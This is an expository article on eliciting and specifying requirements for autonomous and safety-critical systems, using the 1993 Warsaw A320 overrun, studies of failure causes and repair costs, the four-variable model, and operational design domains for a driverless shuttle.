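# Eliciting and defining requirements for autonomous systems that must meet assurance levels

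## What requirements and assurance levels are

Requirements engineering is the work of finding out what a system has to achieve, writing that down, checking it, and revising it when the need or the system's surroundings change. Software engineers began to treat it as a distinct problem in the 1970s, and it became a research field with its own conferences in the 1990s. Most of its basic vocabulary comes from ordinary software and from control systems such as aircraft brakes.

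That vocabulary is harder to apply to autonomous systems. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) defines an autonomous system as one that makes and carries out decisions towards a goal without full, direct human control. Examples include driverless cars, drones and robots that inspect nuclear plants. Some of these systems can kill people, so regulators want evidence that they are safe, and more evidence where a failure would do more harm. Someone must first write the statement that the evidence is meant to support.

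### Requirements, assumptions and specifications

In everyday project talk, a "requirement" can be almost anything a customer wants in a document. A stricter usage goes back to the 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" by the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, which distinguishes three kinds of statement.

A requirement states what must be true in the world once the system is in use, such as "only authorised people enter the building". A specification states what the system itself must do at its boundary, in terms of what it can sense and control, such as "when someone types a valid password, the door unlocks". A domain assumption states what the designers take to be true of the environment whatever the system does, such as "authorised people remember their passwords and keep them secret". These examples come from *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook,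 2004). The lock can check a password but cannot sense whether a person is authorised, so the designers rely on the assumption to connect the two. Easterbrook adds that the same lock could work well in an office and fail in a care home, where residents share passwords because they cannot remember their own.

One relation joins the three. Write A for the assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement:

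A, S ⊨ R

The sign ⊨ means entailment, so R is true in every situation where A and S are both true. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the formula to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. Van Lamsweerde's version, in *From Worlds to Machines*, also requires all the statements on the left to be consistent with one another. Contradictory statements entail anything, so a team with an unnoticed contradiction in its documents could "prove" any requirement.

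Zave also uses the relation to define when requirements work is finished. It explains her remark that, where requirements are concerned, the environment is "the only thing". R and A both describe the environment, and S mentions only events that the machine and the environment share, leaving the inside of the machine to its programmers.

Van Lamsweerde sorts assumptions by how they can fail. Domain properties are laws of nature, which nobody can change. Domain hypotheses are facts that happen to hold, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below −50 °C. Expectations are things that people or other devices ought to do but that the system cannot enforce, so they need the support of a manual or a training course. His running example is an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the engine speeds up because the driver wants to move off. On a hot day, the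 air conditioning can also make the engine speed up, and the controller then releases the handbrake on a stationary car while still meeting its specification.

### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw and struck an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. Textbooks use the accident to show the harm a false domain assumption can cause, though they usually oversimplify what happened.

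In Easterbrook's version, the requirement allows reverse thrust only when the aircraft is moving on the runway, because turning engine power against the direction of travel is especially dangerous in flight. Software cannot sense whether the aircraft is moving on the runway, so the specification enables reverse thrust if and only if sensors on the wheels send pulses. This relies on the assumptions that the sensors pulse if and only if the wheels turn, and that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. The second assumption fails when the aircraft touches down lightly on a wet runway. Van Lamsweerde gives much the same account and attributes the failure to aquaplaning, in which tyres ride on a film of water and do not spin up.

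The real logic was different. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), each of the three braking devices had its own condition:

- The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that kill lift, extended if the shock absorbers on both main legs carried enough load to compress them (at least 6,300 kg each), or if the wheels on both main legs were turning faster than 72 knots.
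- The thrust reversers worked only if both shock absorbers were under that load. Wheel rotation played no part.
- The wheel brakes, in their normal mode, worked once the wheels on both sides had passed a set fraction of a speed that the brake computer calculated.

Take the reversers, whose condition is the simplest, and put them into the relation:

- R: reverse thrust is available when the aircraft is on the runway, and at no other time.
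- S: reverse thrust is available if and only if the load switches on both main legs are closed.
- A: the load switches on both main legs are closed if and only if the aircraft is on the runway.

Substituting A into S gives R, so the argument is valid. But A contains two claims. The first is that if the switches are closed, the aircraft is on the runway. The argument that the reversers stay shut in flight relies on this claim, which nothing at Warsaw contradicted. The second is that if the aircraft is on the runway, the switches are closed, which was false for nine seconds at Warsaw.

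This happened mostly because of how the aircraft approached and landed. Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, so the pilot added 20 knots to the approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The wind had also shifted behind the aircraft, and the tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, against a limit of 10. To counter the crosswind, the pilot landed with the right wing low. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway at an airspeed of 151.5 knots, where the Main Commission would have expected about 130. At that speed the wings still produced so much lift that the landing gear legs did not carry enough load to close the switches. The left switch did not close until 1,525 metres along the runway. The spoilers' alternative condition was not met either, because the left wheels, which were off the runway or barely touching its wet surface, had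 not reached 72 knots. The crew could not override the lock-out.

After that the devices worked as intended. The spoilers were fully extended two seconds later, and the engines reached full reverse in five. The wheel brakes took about four seconds to take effect. Water on the runway contributed to that lag and to a drop of about 30% in deceleration over the last 180 metres. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots. The Main Commission calculated that, at the average deceleration achieved, it would have needed roughly another 310 metres to stop. The nine-second delay had used up 755 metres. The comparison is rough, because an aircraft braking from first contact would have used part of that distance anyway, but it suggests that the delay was an important factor in the overrun.

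During those nine seconds, the aircraft's right wheels were on the runway, and its nose wheel touched down after three seconds, but its wings still carried much of its weight. Zave and Jackson ask engineers to give each basic term a *designation*, a plain description of what the term refers to in the world. A designation of "on the runway" would have forced someone to decide how to treat an aircraft that was partly landed and partly flying.

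The braking logic was only part of the explanation for the accident. The Main Commission put the crew's decisions first, noted that they could still have gone around for another attempt, and said that the design features "affected" their actions. Ladkin (1996), who had earlier suggested that Warsaw might be a failure of requirements, reported an objection from Clive Leyman, an engineer who had worked on the A320's landing gear. Leyman held that designers may count on pilots to fly within the aircraft's limits, and that no practical design can tolerate every departure from them. In van Lamsweerde's terms, "the crew lands at about the normal speed" was a legitimate expectation. The objection is fair, but it is weaker in this case because an expectation needs a procedure to back it, and Lufthansa's windshear procedure called for extra speed. Crews were to hold up to 20 extra knots until the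 flare (the moment the pilot raises the nose to land) if the runway was long enough, but the manual gave them no method for working out whether it was.

### Validation, verification and assurance levels

An inspector could have tested the A320's reversers against their specification and found nothing wrong. Engineers call this verification, which means checking whether the built system meets its requirements. Easterbrook splits it into two questions, whether the program satisfies the specification and whether the specification, given the assumptions, satisfies the requirements. If people write everything down precisely enough, both questions have objective answers, and a computer could in principle check them.

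The other kind, validation of requirements, means checking whether the team has found all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts about the domain. This is a question about the world that no proof can settle, and two competent people can disagree about it. The review *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025) describes validation as highly dependent on knowledge of the field in which the system will work. The engineers in Ladkin's exchange had reached the same view from experience, and several of them doubted that software engineers would have the training to spot such a problem. To question the load switches, someone would have needed to know how an aircraft behaves when it lands fast with one wing low.

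Requirements also divide by what they constrain. A functional requirement, as Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015), in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, present it, describes a function from inputs to outputs, f: I → O, such as from switch positions to spoiler positions. A non-functional requirement limits how well the system performs the function: how quickly, how accurately, how reliably. The word "non-functional" makes these sound like extras. At the speed the Warsaw aircraft was doing when its left switch closed, each second of delay cost nearly 80 metres of runway, so a spoiler that extended correctly but ten seconds late would have been close to useless. (Cheng and colleagues place functional requirements at the system's boundary, which makes them specifications in Zave and Jackson's sense. Many industrial documents do the same, and a reader has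 to look at what a sentence is about, not at its label.)

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a required property, usually safety. An assurance level is a grade that sets how rigorous the development and evidence behind that confidence must be. Engineers choose the level by analyzing hazards and the harm that a failure could cause. Civil aviation uses development assurance levels (DAL), from E up to A. General industrial safety uses safety integrity levels (SIL), from 1 up to 4, and road vehicles use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A up to D. Developers often present the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system has the property. A higher level requires them to look harder for mistakes in both the requirements and the code, but it doesn't identify which assumptions might be wrong.

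### What autonomy changes

*Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinto, 2023) explains autonomy by contrasting it with controllers, such as an A320's braking system. A controller's designers can bound its environment with an envelope, a set of limits on physical variables such as speed, load and temperature. They can also bound what people ask of it, because people use switches or dials to give it commands from a finite, well-defined set. The controller works over short periods, so its predictions are fairly accurate, and its designers usually have a good model of whatever it controls. A person handles anything larger or vaguer, such as assessing the weather or deciding whether to land, and breaks it down into commands.

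An autonomous system must interpret its surroundings and its goals for itself, work that people used to do. Pinto argues that both are hard to bound at design time, which leaves the environment under-specified and the set of goals open. The system also plans much further ahead, where predictions are poor. Which plan counts as best depends on a cost function in which people have tried to encode preferences, such as which choices are safer or more ethical.

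All three terms of the Zave–Jackson relation are harder to define for autonomous systems. Nobody can list the requirements R in full because the set of goals is open, or the assumptions A because the environment is under-specified. The specification S is harder to define because of what Pinto calls the semantic gap between what the sensors measure and what those measurements mean. A load switch on landing gear is a crude sign that an aircraft is on the ground, but an engineer can say in one sentence how it works and, with some thought, when it will mislead. A camera produces pixels, and getting from those to "there is a child behind that parked van" usually requires a model trained on data. No one can write down the conditions under which that inference holds. At best, developers can say how often it was right on a set of test images. The relation then becomes one of probability instead of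 entailment. Van Lamsweerde, writing about requirements of the form "in at least X% of cases", found that the arguments become much more complicated and that engineers had little to help them.

The Warsaw findings show how much work a human crew does for a controller. The Main Commission faulted the crew for not reacting to the gap between airspeed and ground speed, for ignoring the wind arrow on their display, and for continuing after touching down so far along the runway. The A320's designers expected pilots to handle these things. In an aircraft with no pilot, each of these expectations would have to become a requirement on the system, as would everything else a good crew notices that no commission has yet listed.

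Pinto separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric, or random, uncertainty is inherent in the phenomenon, so more study will not remove it. Thermal noise in a sensor is the standard example: no one can predict the next reading exactly, but engineers can measure the spread and describe it with a probability distribution. The strength of the next gust over a runway is also largely aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more knowledge could reduce it. A team has this kind of uncertainty, even if it doesn't realize it, when it has not asked whether a fast, banked landing can leave one load switch open for nine seconds.

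The usual engineering defences work much better against random failures. If a sensor may fail, designers fit three and use the majority reading. But three load switches on the A320's left leg would all have indicated that the aircraft had not landed. For cases where people know too little to choose a probability distribution, Pinto points to other mathematics, such as the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. It lets an analyst assign weight to a whole set of possibilities without dividing it among them, and so record that one of them is true without claiming to know which. However, it doesn't help with possibilities that are missing from the set.

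Designers can simplify the problem by restricting the conditions in which a system may run, its operational design domain, but they still have to describe those conditions. The regulators and assurance bodies whose views Abeywickrama and colleagues collected want a complete and correct account of the operating domain and its boundaries, and an assurance case that explicitly states its assumptions about the environment. This is difficult because, as Pinto wrote in *Requirement Specification, Analysis and Verification for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the environments and goals that an autonomous system must understand are "not fully known and clearly identifiable at design time", but assurance still requires someone to define in advance how the system should interact with them.

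## How much depends on the early stage: the evidence for and against

Engineers who ask for more time to work on requirements usually give two reasons: serious failures start with the requirements, and an error in a requirement costs far more to repair late than early. People tend to quote these claims together, but the claims rest on different data, and either could be true without the other. If missing requirements caused half of all accidents, but fixing each omission on the last day of testing took ten minutes, the first claim would be true and the second false.

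### Where serious failures start

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, examined 387 software errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She classed 209 of them as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. She traced each error back from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the project that had made the mistake likely.

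About half of the safety-related faults were functions that existed but did not meet the requirements. In other cases the program lacked an operation it needed (often a check that incoming data were plausible), used a wrong value for a limit, or interacted wrongly with another component. The faults between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers. The others arose mainly because someone had failed to recognise or understand a requirement. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of those safety-related cases.

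Lutz also had a comparison group of harmless errors, which the accident studies below lack. The harmless errors came more often from the design phase, while the dangerous ones came from inadequate requirements. Both groups came from the same projects and testing, so differences between organisations cannot explain the contrast. But her data cover only two spacecraft, and the testers caught these errors before launch, so it is uncertain whether they would have caused a failure.

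For failures in service, industrial engineers often turn to the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE's *Out of control* (2003) examines incidents in which control systems failed. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the analysis covers 34 incidents and gives each a primary cause:

| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
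|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

HSE kept this analysis unchanged from the 1995 edition and says its lessons still apply. The trade article *Avoiding errors when designing safety systems* (IPESearch, 2024) describes the booklet as one of the most cited publications on functional safety.

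The 44% figure rests on only 15 of 34 incidents. Even if the 34 were a random sample, a standard 95% interval for the share would run from about 29% to 61%. The sample was probably not random, because HSE wrote the booklet to raise awareness, using case studies that show how people could have prevented obvious defects. If it chose incidents with that aim, it will have favoured causes that look preventable, such as poor specification. FMLink goes beyond the data in concluding that about three-fifths of "all control system failures" are built in before operation begins.

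The largest of the accident samples comes from NASA. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* describes 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly. About 90% involved spacecraft, launch vehicles, aircraft or missiles. Her teams judged that extra code could have averted the problem in 22 of the 55 incidents (40%). Ordinary programming mistakes accounted for only 10 incidents, and none came from a compiler, an operating system or the choice of programming language.

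Prokop doubts that all 22 should be attributed to requirements, though she mentions the possibility, since missing code often reflects a missing requirement. She thinks requirements in practice are far less detailed than they would need to be to prevent many of these errors. Her example is the F-22 fighter, which lost navigation and communication on its first deployment in 2007 when it crossed the international date line. She asks whether someone should have written a requirement about the date line, or whether a test that imitated a real flight would have been a better way to find the problem. The hard part of writing such a requirement would have been thinking of the date line in the first place.

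Prokop's teams also judged that people could not have foreseen 9 of the 22 cases (16% of the whole sample) with reasonable effort. That leaves 13 incidents (24%) in which code was absent and someone could reasonably have known that the system needed it. Prokop calls these ratings highly subjective, and some are open to challenge. Her table lists the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as unforeseeable, although a faulty sensor is among the first things a hazard analysis considers. It also lists the 2012 crash of a Tu-204 airliner as unforeseeable, citing "unanticipated landing circumstances coupled with design features", but that description also fits the Warsaw accident nineteen years earlier.

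Counting absent code can also miss requirements errors, because code that faithfully carries out a wrong requirement is not absent. DeSalvo and Fogarty (2016), in *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes*, give an example in which the requirement itself stated the wrong transition time for a handshake between two aircraft systems. They did the study at Boeing for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It drew on eight scenarios from real operations and on a questionnaire to ten Boeing specialists, each with more than 20 years in aviation. They arrived at four root causes:

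- incomplete, incorrect or missing requirements
- incorrect implementation of correct requirements, such as a wrong plus or minus sign in a control law
- inadequate analysis of how a change to one system affects the others
- incomplete or incorrect planning of the programme and the technical work

This list cannot show what share of failures comes from requirements. The FAA had commissioned a study of requirements errors, so the researchers looked for events in which such errors might have played a part. They also note that tracing back from accidents does not find every requirements problem.

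The study is more useful for explaining why these errors persist. On a 1949 Boeing 377, the systems were physically separate, and one designer could define the interfaces between them fairly easily. On a Boeing 787, many functions share a computing platform, so the failure of one component can affect many systems. Each system may respond acceptably on its own while the combined effect is unacceptable. A team that writes requirements for one system at a time can easily miss the combined effect.

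### What accident samples leave out

Accident samples would overstate the share of engineers' mistakes that involve requirements, even if investigators classified every case perfectly, because verification catches most coding mistakes before a system enters service but is much less likely to catch mistakes in the specification. DeSalvo and Fogarty call the existing aviation processes "robust at identifying software bugs".

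This effect can be strong. Suppose a project has 900 coding errors and 100 requirements errors, and its checks remove 99% of the coding errors and 90% of the requirements errors. Nine coding errors and ten requirements errors remain, so requirements errors make up more than half of the errors that reach service, although they were only a tenth of the original errors. This bias undermines the idea that most mistakes are requirements mistakes, but it matters less for deciding where to put effort, because a safety engineer cares more about the mistakes that get through the checks.

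Other biases are more serious. Prokop's teams could include only incidents with credible documentation, which favours spectacular losses over less visible failures. More than half of their cases involve spacecraft. Hindsight also biases the findings, because once investigators know how a system failed, they can nearly always write a requirement that would have prevented it.

Counting only the primary cause of each accident also distorts the results. The Warsaw investigators put the crew's decisions first among the causes, so that accident would be counted under operation and the braking logic would be left out.

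These studies also examined only systems in which something had gone wrong. Systems that ran for years without trouble may have had just as many gaps in their requirements. Without comparing the two groups, nobody can work out how much a gap raises the chance of an accident.

### What a late repair costs

Advocates of early work often illustrate the second claim with a curve of repair costs that climbs steeply from the requirements phase to operation. The best-known version is in the software engineer Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, which used data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s. The cost of a repair rose about a hundredfold before delivery on large projects, but much less on small ones.

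Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, traced nearly every citation for this curve to Boehm's book or his related work. They found only nine sources that drew on real projects, including the four in the book. Those four did not publish their data points, and for two of them it is unclear whether "cost" meant hours of work or money.

NASA has its own version of the curve, for projects such as large spacecraft and military aircraft. Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004), in *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, estimated it by three methods, one of which used a hypothetical project. Their figures for a requirements error found in operation range from 29 to more than 1,500 times the original cost. Menzies and colleagues count the paper among the nine sources with real data because it covers five NASA projects. But they found that,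 of the nine earlier results it lists as "studies", only Boehm's used actual project data and four were fictitious examples.

Feiler, Goodenough and colleagues (2013) published another set of figures at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), in *Four Pillars for Improving the Quality of Safety-Critical Software-Reliant Systems*. They attribute 70% of errors in embedded safety-critical software to requirements and architecture design, with requirements accounting for half of that. They also say that 80% of all errors stay hidden until system integration or later, when fixing one can cost 300 to 1,000 times as much. The figures come from earlier publications, including Boehm's book, so they are not independent support for his curve.

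The next table compares estimates of the cost of fixing a requirements error, by the phase in which someone finds it. Costs are relative to a fix during the requirements phase, which counts as 1.

| Source | Design | Code or build | Test | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm's book, as the NASA team cited it | 5 | 10 | 50 | not given |
| Stecklein and colleagues | 3–8 | 7–16 | 21–78 | 29 to over 1,500 |
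| Menzies and colleagues (median working time) | 0.7–0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8–2.5 | not measured |

The last row comes from 171 software projects completed between 2006 and 2014. Developers logged their time in minutes and recorded the phases in which each defect was introduced and removed. Menzies and colleagues divided the time spent on each review, inspection or test by the number of defects it dealt with. For errors introduced in the requirements phase, the median time per defect was 13 minutes at the first review, 33 minutes in integration testing and 24 minutes in system testing. A fiftyfold rise from 13 minutes would have been almost eleven hours. Across all the phases they compared, the only statistically significant increase was a threefold one for planning errors fixed during unit testing.

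This rules out the steep curve for these projects, at least before delivery, but it is weaker evidence that costs did not rise at all. Requirements errors showed larger increases than design or coding errors. At the 90th percentile, where only a tenth of repairs took longer, the time rose from 42 minutes at the first review to 126 in system testing. Repair times varied so much that these increases could not be statistically distinguished from noise. Menzies and colleagues also defined the effect strictly, requiring the cost in a late phase to exceed the sum of the costs in all earlier phases.

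All 171 projects used the Team Software Process (TSP), in which developers review their own work against personal checklists, colleagues inspect it, and a trained coach checks the data. The SEI developed TSP, and two of the paper's four authors disclose that they worked there. The four argue that TSP mainly improves record-keeping and is too modest a change to eliminate a widespread effect. They may be right, but they had no projects without TSP for comparison, and they list TSP's discipline among the possible reasons for the flat result. The TSP teams removed 44% of their defects before coding began, whereas in the projects behind the SEI's figures, 80% of errors lasted until integration or later.

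A flat cost curve might itself be a benefit of early work. Menzies and colleagues mention a missile defence system with a million lines of safety-critical code, where the cost of repairs rose only slowly through implementation and testing. Boehm attributed this to a process that had removed the risks in the architecture early on. If he was right, a project's flat curve is weak evidence that the early stage can be skipped. Menzies and colleagues conclude only that methods for finding problems sooner do not have a guaranteed return.

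### Systems with hardware and certificates

The 171 projects have little in common with projects to build a certified aircraft or a robot. The median project lasted 61 days, had a team of six and produced about 4,200 lines of code. Banking, consumer applications and design tools were among the most common fields. There were 19 aviation projects and 15 for medical devices, but only two for embedded systems. Menzies and colleagues tried to look at subsets of the data but concluded that they were too small to test. Many projects also covered only part of development. The paper lists the first and last phases of 148 projects, and 36 of those ran from requirements to system testing.

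The logs also omit much of the work of repairing a certified system. At the two highest software levels in civil aviation, A and B, developers must show that their tests have exercised the program's decisions. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. A team that changes such code must restore that evidence and work out how the change affects connected systems, which DeSalvo and Fogarty found people did badly. If the faulty requirement determined where a sensor sits or how strong a part is, someone must also rebuild hardware. It is reasonable to expect a steeper curve under these conditions, but this expectation is based on how the work is done, not on measurements.

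The existing measurements for comparable work are mixed. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. Records of more than 66,000 defects at Hughes Aircraft suggest that the cost of a fix need not rise exponentially, or even rise at every step. But participants from Toshiba and IBM at an expert workshop reported that defects found after delivery on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix, respectively, as those found early. A report from the telecommunications company Nortel also described a steep rise in cost between system testing and the field. Menzies and colleagues, who collected all these results, could not get the raw data for any of them. Their own data stop at delivery and so cannot contradict the reports from the field.

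### What the evidence supports

The evidence supports the first claim in a limited form. Lutz, HSE and Prokop used different material and methods, and all traced a large part of the serious problems to missing or inadequate requirements or missing logic. A fair estimate is that these account for between a quarter and a half of failures in service. Nobody has the data to be more exact, and the estimate covers only the errors that got past the checks.

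The second claim is much weaker. The hundredfold multiplier for repair costs failed as a general rule for software before delivery in the largest test of it up to 2016. For certified systems with their own hardware, repair costs are still likely to rise steeply after delivery, but none of the published ratios is solid enough to use in a budget. A manager can make a better case for early work by citing the errors that get through than by citing the money saved on repairs.

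The kind of early work matters as well. Feiler and colleagues quote a NASA breakdown in which 33% of requirements errors were missing requirements and 21% were incomplete ones. Ambiguous, inconsistent and over-specified requirements together made up 17%. Rewording existing requirements therefore addresses a fairly small part of the problem, and the larger part is finding what nobody has written down. Some requirements will emerge only after the requirements phase, however much a team spends on it. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports that engineers on spacecraft and similar systems continue to discover requirements after deployment. Prokop recommends reserving part of the test effort for abnormal conditions and unexpected inputs.

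A small US Army trial suggests that a deliberate search can find many problems in requirements. In *Architecture-led Requirements and Safety Analysis of an Aircraft Survivability Situational Awareness System*, Feiler describes how SEI researchers built a formal model from the existing requirements documents for a system that warns pilots of threats and obstacles. They reported about 85 problems, 70 of them from analysing the requirements. For example, the documents set no overall time limit for delivering hazard data to the pilot and did not specify how old the data could be. The researchers noticed many of the problems while building the model, before running any analysis tools on it.

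Feiler argues that finding these problems before the Army invited bids could have saved money or time, but the trial did not measure either. Several findings were still unconfirmed when he wrote. The suppliers of one component had also found some of the problems independently, so ordinary development would have caught at least those.

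## Drawing the system boundary and describing the operating environment

The team starts looking for unwritten requirements before it drafts any requirements. It describes how people will use the system, lists everything the system will interact with, decides which of those things the team is responsible for, and records its assumptions about the rest.

### From a concept of operations to a boundary

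A concept of operations briefly describes how a system will work in use, in terms its users would recognise. Hussain, Caritey and colleagues wrote one for a driverless urban shuttle in *Integration of AI Specifications into Design Standards*. On a normal day, an operations centre activates the shuttle, which leaves the depot, calls at its stops, reports its position and condition along the way, and returns to the depot.

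They also described two abnormal scenarios. In the first, the shuttle detects bad weather or a fault that prevents it from continuing. It performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, a controlled stop in the safest place available, then reports to the centre and switches off its driving system until the centre reactivates it. In the second, an internal failure forces an emergency manoeuvre. These scenarios reveal more requirements than the normal one. Someone has to answer the shuttle's report, and there has to be a safe place to stop where the radio link works.

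The team must also state which tasks the system will perform alone. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that carries packages around an office but cannot load them. A person loads the robot, so its safety depends partly on how well that person does the job.

The next step is to list what the system interacts with. For the shuttle, this would include passengers, other road users, the remote operator, the mobile network, satellite positioning, the map supplier, traffic lights, depot staff, the road surface and the weather. Hawkins and colleagues warn against leaving out interactions unrelated to the system's task. For the shuttle, one example is a fire engine that needs to get past.

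The team then draws the boundary through this list. Kansas State's *Identify the System Boundary*, a set of teaching slides, describes how this can go wrong in either direction. A team that imagines the boundary too large writes requirements for things that someone else controls. A team that imagines it too small omits requirements for things that are its own responsibility. For a driverless shuttle, four items are often in doubt:

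| Item | If it is inside, the team must specify | If it is outside, the team must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Response time, training, number of shuttles per operator | That someone competent answers within a stated time |
| Map | Accuracy, and how soon it shows a change to the road | That the supplier's accuracy and update figures are true |
| Communication link | Coverage, delay, and what happens when it drops | That the network covers the whole route |
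| Traffic lights and roadside beacons | Message content and behaviour after a fault | That the signals are correct and visible |

Hussain and colleagues include the operations centre and the infrastructure in the wider transport system, but they require the vehicle to ensure its own safety. A remote operator can ask for a non-emergency stop, for example, but the vehicle assesses the request and carries out the stop itself. After a minimal risk stop, however, the vehicle may not move off until the operator acts. The operator can ask it to creep to a better place at no more than 6 km/h. If the vehicle has stopped across a junction, the operator's response time determines how long it stays there.

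Everything outside the boundary needs a written assumption. Under the FAA's requirements handbook, engineers should give the type, range, precision and units of each quantity they make assumptions about, and a rationale for each assumption. "The gap between messages never exceeds two seconds anywhere on the route, according to a survey in March" would meet this standard, but "The network is reliable" would not. The survey date also helps a later reader decide when to check the assumption again.

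### The four-variable model

A boundary drawn in words can hide the fact that the system has no means of sensing something it is supposed to respond to. Parnas and Madey (1995) published a model that exposes this problem. It separates four kinds of quantity, which the reverse thrust logic of the Warsaw A320 can illustrate:

- **Monitored quantities** are the things in the world that the system should respond to, such as whether the aircraft is on the runway.
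- **Controlled quantities** are the things in the world that the system changes, such as the position of the reversers.
- **Inputs** are the values that the software reads from sensors, such as the states of the load switches.
- **Outputs** are the values that the software sends to actuators, such as a command to unlock the reversers.

Several relations connect these quantities. NAT describes what nature and the surroundings allow, so it holds the domain assumptions. REQ is the requirement, and it gives the acceptable controlled values for each monitored situation. IN describes which inputs the sensors can produce in each situation, and OUT describes what the actuators do with each output. The software itself, SOFT, turns inputs into outputs. It is acceptable if

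NAT ∩ (IN ; SOFT ; OUT) ⊆ REQ

The semicolon means "followed by", so for anything that happens in the world within the limits of NAT, the chain from sensors through software to actuators must produce a result that REQ permits.

*From System Requirements to Software Requirements in the Four-Variable Model* explains that, in this model, the system requirements and the hardware set bounds on the software. Engineers do not write the software's requirements directly, but must find a program that fits within those bounds. Sometimes no such program exists. The paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition for one to exist, which is roughly that for every input the software might receive, there must be an output that is acceptable in all the situations that could have produced that input.

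The Warsaw logic fails this condition. Just after touchdown both load switches were still open, as they are in flight. The reversers must be locked in flight and available on the runway, but the input is the same in both cases, so no program that reads only those switches can meet the requirement. The designers could add a sensor, weaken the requirement or rely on an assumption about how crews land.

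The same check works on a driverless shuttle. Suppose the shuttle is required to slow down when a child is standing behind a parked van. If the van hides the child completely, the cameras produce the same image whether or not the child is there. The team has to replace the requirement with one the shuttle can meet, such as slowing down beside any parked vehicle large enough to hide a child. Journeys will take longer, because the shuttle will now slow down for many vans with nobody behind them.

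The model is less useful when a child is visible but a learned component might miss them, because nobody can specify exactly when such a component will succeed.

### Writing the operational design domain

The operational design domain describes the conditions that a system is meant to handle. For road vehicles, the international standard is ISO 34503, published as ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023). It applies mainly to vehicles that drive themselves only in limited conditions, and it sorts those conditions into three classes:

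- **Scenery elements** have a fixed location. They include zones, roads, junctions, bridges and signs. A traffic light belongs here because it stays in one place, even though its colour changes.
- **Environmental conditions** include weather, airborne particles such as fog and dust, light, and connectivity.
- **Dynamic elements** are the things that move, which means other traffic and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

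Each class divides into more specific attributes, and developers state which values they permit and exclude. They may add their own attributes, but must give an objective way to measure every attribute. Permitting a general term permits everything under it, so a developer who permits "rainfall" without a limit also permits cloudbursts. Permitting a zone likewise permits everything inside it, apart from explicit exclusions.

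Some limits depend on other conditions. In ISO's example, a vehicle may travel at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. A simple checklist cannot express such a rule. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), the British specification that preceded the ISO standard, therefore shows a second format made of short sentences. "We allow" introduces the permitted values, "we do not allow" introduces the excluded ones, and exceptions follow, such as a ban on motorways in rain.

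Khastgir includes the domain of a real trial, which the Capri project held off the public road in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The domain permitted shared space with pedestrians, wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm/h, light and moderate snow, and operation by day or night. The checklist version allowed snow and standing water on the ground in "small depths only", while the sentence version allowed both without mentioning depth. Neither version gave a maximum depth, so an operator would have had to guess whether a puddle was too deep.

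A limit can be unusable even when it is stated in numbers. In another of Khastgir's examples, the permitted bends have a "radius of curvature" of less than 1/500 m. Read literally, that allows only bends with a radius below two millimetres. Khastgir probably meant curvature, which would allow bends with a radius of more than 500 metres. Khastgir classifies snowfall by how far a person can see, because the rate of snowfall is difficult to measure, but a person's view is a poor guide to what radar or a laser scanner can detect. In 2025 the British Standards Institution replaced the specification with *Operational design domain* (2025), which is a guide to the ISO standard and adds detailed examples for wind and rain.

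### A driverless shuttle in six attributes

Consider a shuttle that runs on a three-kilometre loop between a railway station and a hospital. The limits here are illustrative.

| Attribute | Class | Permitted | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Scenery | The mapped loop, except stretches with roadworks | Satellite positioning, plus cameras that detect cones and signs |
| Rain | Environmental | Light rain | Rain sensor on the windscreen |
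| Fog | Environmental | Visibility of at least 200 m | Roadside sensor that reports by radio |
| Connection | Environmental | No gap of more than 2 s between messages from the operations centre | Timer on the shuttle |
| Speed | Dynamic | Up to 25 km/h when dry, 15 km/h in rain | Wheel sensors |
| Other road users | Dynamic | Pedestrians, cyclists and motor vehicles, but not horse riders | Cameras and laser scanner |

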